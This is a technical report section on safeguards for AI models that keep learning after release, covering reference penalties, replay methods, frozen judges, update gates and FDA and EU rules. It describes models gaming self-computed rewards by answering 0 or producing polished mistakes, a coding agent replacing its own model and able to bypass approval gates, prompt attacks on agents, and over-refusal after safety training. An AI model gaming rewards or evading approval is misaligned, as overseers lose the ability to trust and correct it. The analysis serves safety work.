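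Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any fixed policy. This goes further than the contradiction supports, because the contradiction concerns the length of programs, not whether a filter can recognise a harmful request. For instance, no prompt can get past a filter that blocks every prompt, though such a filter is useless. Vassilev also cites recent tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and these support the practical conclusion.

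The proof does not show how to find a successful attack or how common such attacks are. It also does not address drift, because it concerns hostile prompts rather than changes caused by learning. NIST advises continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. Vassilev aims to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. This is harder with a system that keeps learning, because an update could make a blocked attack work again.

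## What can keep a self-evaluating learner within set limits?

The firmest limit is to test every update against the original system and reject any that fail. Developers can also slow harmful drift during training, for example by penalising changes to the model, repeating safety training or freezing parts of the model. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the better of these methods cut harmful answers to a few per cent with little loss of task performance, although some made the models refuse many harmless requests. Most of these experiments trained models on supplied answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about systems that score themselves.

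### A penalty for distance from a reference model

Many training programs penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. As in the objective given earlier, the penalty is a constant β times the distance between the new probabilities, π, and those of the reference, π_ref:

distance = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The distance is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

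Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 0.60 and earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β = 1. By the exponential update described earlier, the best new odds for the answer are e (about 2.72) times its odds under the reference. A fixed reference always has odds of 0.60 to 0.40, so the probability rises to 0.80 and stays there however long training continues. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after every round, each round multiplies the odds by e.

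| Round | Probability, fixed reference | Probability, moving reference | Distance moved in this round, moving reference | Distance from the start, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

A limit on each step therefore does not limit the total change. A developer who tracked only step size would see it shrink and might conclude that the model was stabilizing, even though its distance from the original had quadrupled.

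Moving references are common because they let a model keep improving. Wang and colleagues reset theirs at every step to keep each update close to the model that produced the answers. Their method still collapsed in two of 30 combinations of model and test, while TTRL collapsed in three and RENT, which rewards confidence, collapsed in 11. The methods differ in several ways, so these counts do not isolate the effect of the reference, but they show that small steps alone do not prevent collapse.

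A fixed reference provides little protection if the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, the odds can grow by a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise the probability in the example from 0.60 to over 0.9999. Intuitor's main experiments used a coefficient of 0.005. Training normally stops far short of the theoretical optimum, but a penalty that weak rules out very little by itself.

The average distance can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model goes from answering 1% of harmful requests to answering 99%. If nothing else changes, its average distance from the reference is only 0.0045, a twentieth of the distance in the first round of the example. If the training questions include no harmful requests, the change does not affect the penalty.

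### Stability and the ability to adapt

A penalty restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. The coding model from the earlier example learned an old function name before the library's developers changed it. Suppose the model gives the new name with a probability of 0.001, and a test rewards it for doing so. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, that probability can rise only to about 0.003. To raise it to one half, the model's developer would have to lower β to 0.145. But a harmful answer that started at 0.001 and earned the same reward could then become just as common.

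This is the trade-off between stability and the ability to adapt. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) tries to soften it by penalising changes mainly to the weights that matter for earlier lessons. For a single weight w, suppose the safe model has w = 0 and a new task works best with w = 1. Training then minimises

loss = ½(w − 1)² + ½k w²,

where k is the strength of the penalty multiplied by the weight's importance for safety. The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + k). With k = 0.25 the weight moves to 0.8, most of the way to the new task, and with k = 4 it moves only to 0.2. EWC gives every weight its own k, so unimportant weights can move freely. It cannot satisfy both aims if they need different values of the same weight.

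In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared EWC with other ways of preserving safety. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests and to harmless ones that look similar. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary mathematics or programming and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

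| Method | Harmful answers after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful answers after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Matching the safe model's internal states on the new task (LwF) | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Matching the safe model's outputs on stored safety prompts (DER) | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
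| Blocking updates that conflict with stored safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |

EWC preserved most of the gain in mathematics but little of the safety. In programming, it preserved much more of the safety but lost more than half of the programming score. DER and A-GEM did much better on both safety and task performance, so the trade-off between them need not be severe when the new task and the safety lessons concern different requests.

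### Replaying safety examples

DER and A-GEM both rely on replaying stored examples during later training. A-GEM uses them to check the direction of each update. Suppose the slope of the new task's loss is (−2, 3) for two weights and the slope of the safety loss is (1, 0). Following the first slope downhill would raise the first weight, which would increase the safety loss. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and follows (0, 3) downhill instead, leaving the first weight unchanged.

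A few stored safety examples can be enough to keep harmful answers rare. When Alssum and colleagues made 10% of the mathematics training data harmful, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful answers to 76.7% of the test requests. DER reduced this to 2.3% with 250 stored examples and to 3.5% with only 50, or 1% of the size of the training set. A-GEM did worse, at 16.6%. LwF, which stores no safety examples, held the figure to 2.7%. When 20% of the data was harmful, however, LwF's figure jumped to 55.6%, while DER's reached only 3.5%.

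Replay can make a model refuse more harmless requests that look suspicious, a problem that task scores do not show. After fine-tuning on the data with 10% harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of such requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Replay can teach a model either to give the safe answers stored with the replayed examples or to reproduce the original model's probabilities on them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the two in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B successively on completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added the same 500 safety examples, 350 pairing a harmful request with a refusal and 150 pairing a harmless one with a helpful answer. The table shows results after all three tasks. "Harmful" is the percentage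 of harmful requests answered, "refused" is the percentage of suspicious-looking but harmless requests refused, and "code" is a similarity score out of 100.

| Training | Mistral harmful | Mistral refused | Mistral code | Llama harmful | Llama refused | Llama code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 13.0 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 7.3 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 54.1 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 52.8 |
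| Tasks and stored safe answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 53.4 |
| Tasks and original probabilities | 46.7 | 18.1 | 53.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 53.9 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 53.6 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 53.7 |

The code scores are almost the same for every kind of training, although the models behave very differently. Matching the original model preserved its faults as well as its strengths. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests both before and after training, and Llama remained overcautious. In the study by Alssum and colleagues, the same technique worked well because the reference model had just received safety training.

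The stored answers improved Mistral's safety far beyond its starting point, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in this deliberately difficult set. On an easier set, refusals rose from 4.8% to 28.0%. In the two task orders tested, a more even mix of harmful and harmless examples lowered refusals on the difficult set by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful answers by one to six.

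The share of harmful requests that Llama answered after training also depended on the order of the tasks, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% without replay. When science questions came first, training on them raised the rate only to 10.4%, but in the two orders where they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A developer therefore cannot find the total effect of training by measuring each task separately and adding the results.

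Replay counters forgetting, but it may not overcome a reward for harmful behaviour, as Williams and colleagues found in their therapy experiment. The replayed examples also need to come from outside the model. Wang and colleagues store a model's answers to a question the first time all its samples agree, and train on them again if the majority answer later changes. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but if the unanimous answer was wrong, replay would preserve the mistake.

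### Parts of the model closed to learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating a model into stable components, which produce its safe behaviour, and plastic components, which learn from use. Samuel similarly prevented learning from changing the piece-advantage term. The Initiative points out that in today's language models the same weights support both safety and ability, so there is no obvious way to separate them.

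A model's behaviour can change even if its existing weights are frozen during training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. They merged the additions into the model after each task. Without replay, harmful answers still rose by an average of 16.6 points for Mistral and 27.7 for Llama over six task orders. Similarly, in the earlier toy formula, refusals can fall while caution stays fixed.

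Holding a known safety mechanism steady, as Liu and colleagues did with refusal features, is more promising, provided it is the right mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined a simpler target, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They measured how closely the direction of this difference after training matched the original, with 1 meaning no change. Mistral scored 0.976 after training to match the original probabilities and 0.718 after learning the stored safe answers, but the second model was much safer. In the Llama model that had learned the safe answers, removing the direction eliminated only 6% of refusals, so most refusals must have depended on something else.

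### A judge that does not learn

A frozen judge keeps the standard fixed as the system learns. But the system can still search for answers that the judge overrates, as Zhao and colleagues' model did when its judge was a frozen copy of itself.

Suppose a judge gives right answers a score of 0.9, ordinary mistakes 0, and one rare kind of polished mistake 1. The model starts with 60% right answers, 39% ordinary mistakes and 1% polished ones. With β = 0.05, each round of training multiplies the odds of a polished mistake against a right answer by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. Polished mistakes level off at 11% of answers if the reference is fixed, but reach 87% after three rounds if it moves. A frozen judge therefore needs a fixed reference, regular checks for such mistakes, or both.

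A frozen judge also goes out of date. One trained in January may mark down a function name that became correct in March. The developer eventually has to replace or retrain the judge, and should test the new one on answers with known verdicts before relying on it.

### A small supply of checked answers

A few answers with reliable external verdicts are more useful for testing a learner than for diluting its self-computed reward. Consider a model that could either try to solve each problem or always answer 0. Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 from majority votes and are right half the time, while answering 0 earns 1 from the votes and is never right. If a share q of the questions has known answers and the rest use votes, honest attempts earn more only if

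0.6(1 − q) + 0.5q > 1 − q,

which requires q to be more than about 44%. If only 1% of the questions have known answers, each would need about 80 times the weight of an ordinary question to make honesty pay. As a separate test, the same 1% would expose the model at once, because it would get every answer wrong. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 problems in this way to decide when to stop training.

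The test questions must stay out of training, or the learner may memorise them. Even hidden questions become less useful when developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions, because the choices gradually favour versions that happen to do well on those questions. The questions also have to cover every behaviour the developer wants to limit, since checked mathematics answers don't measure refusals.

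### Updates that must pass a test

An update gate applies these checks before users get a new version. The system trains a copy, an external program tests it, and the copy replaces the version in use only if it passes. Cursor's five-hour cycle works this way. Because the version in use stays frozen between updates, the system adapts more slowly than one that changes during each conversation.

The gate has to compare each update with the original as well as with the previous version. Suppose a system refuses 99% of harmful requests at release, and the gate accepts any update that lowers refusals by no more than one percentage point. Twenty such updates could bring the rate down to 79% without a rejection. If the gate also requires the rate to stay within two points of the original, it rejects the third of these updates. The difference between a moving and a fixed reference applies here too,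 but the limit is on the behaviour itself.

A harmful update can also get through a gate after repeated attempts. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. Developers can use fresh test questions, require stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows, or pause learning after several failures.

The experiment in which a coding agent replaced its own model shows why the learner should not control the gate. Irregular argues that companies need two separate controls, one on whether an agent may modify the model and one on how people evaluate and approve the result. An agent that can retrain the model, edit its tests and deploy the new version could bypass the second control even while doing ordinary maintenance.

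Rollback limits the damage when a bad update gets through. It requires a saved copy of everything learning can change, including weights, stored memories and tools. Restoring an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, does not undo the advice the faulty version already gave or remove its outputs from other models' training data. It also discards useful learning, so a company that discovers a fault 30 days after it began loses a month of improvements by returning to the last good version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends detailed logs of what a system learned in use. Such logs could help the company find the cause and repeat the useful training without the harmful part.

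### Agreed limits for medical software

US law already lets a regulator approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, allows a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

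FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
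- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the new version of the guidance also covers when a change still requires another application. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. A plan is optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, and it applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorised with it.

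The 2024 text explicitly includes software that updates itself, which it also calls "continuous learning". It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates and discuss those limits with the agency first. A plan should state how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same change. If devices will adapt differently to individual hospitals or patients, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify this.

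The testing rules resemble a gate with both a fixed and a moving reference. The manufacturer should compare each modified device with the original and with the last modified version, using test data kept out of training. If a change fails the agreed criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and leave the change out.

A similar rule applies when a company seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version that existed before those changes. It can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

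Suppose a heart monitor learns each patient's normal pulse and adjusts its alarm between 100 and 130 beats per minute. The manufacturer can test alarms across that whole range before release, and a program can reject any setting outside it. The device can then learn separately for each patient because its makers know in advance every alarm setting it could learn.

### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also address systems that keep learning after release, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the Act among frameworks that assume a clear line between development and use. Both articles concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants.

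Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which it calls feedback loops. For example, a hiring system that rejects most applicants from one region will later have few successful employees from there to learn from, which may make it reject even more. Training a model on its own majority votes seems to fit this description when the votes are biased. The wording less clearly covers a model that becomes careless or starts answering 0 to everything, and the article sets no numerical limit on drift.

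Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. A change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plans, except that for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

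Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The date for a particular system depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Could these rules cover a model that learns from each user?

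Neither set of rules fits a general-purpose model that changes its weights in response to every user. The FDA regulates medical devices, so its plans don't cover an ordinary chatbot. A medical product built on such a model could have a plan, but the law requires every change to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Learning whatever each user teaches is not a specific change, and with a million users the manufacturer could have a million different versions to compare with the original.

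Articles 15 and 43 of the EU Act could apply if somebody built the model into a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The provider would then have to describe in advance how learning might change the system and its performance. That is possible for a narrow ranking task with fixed tests, but much harder for open-ended conversation. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not a model keeps learning, but have no equivalent of Article 43's rule for changes planned in advance.

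The developer could reduce the problem by freezing the weights and letting the system learn only a short list of settings for each user, such as language, reading level and preferred units. Testers could then check the permitted combinations, as they could with the heart monitor. But the system could no longer learn new skills from its users.

For broader learning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a system may move from the version evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it goes further. It also suggests continuous certification, which would let regulators observe the system's behaviour as it changes. It acknowledges that neither proposal is fully developed. A limit on average distance would also need separate limits on particular harms.
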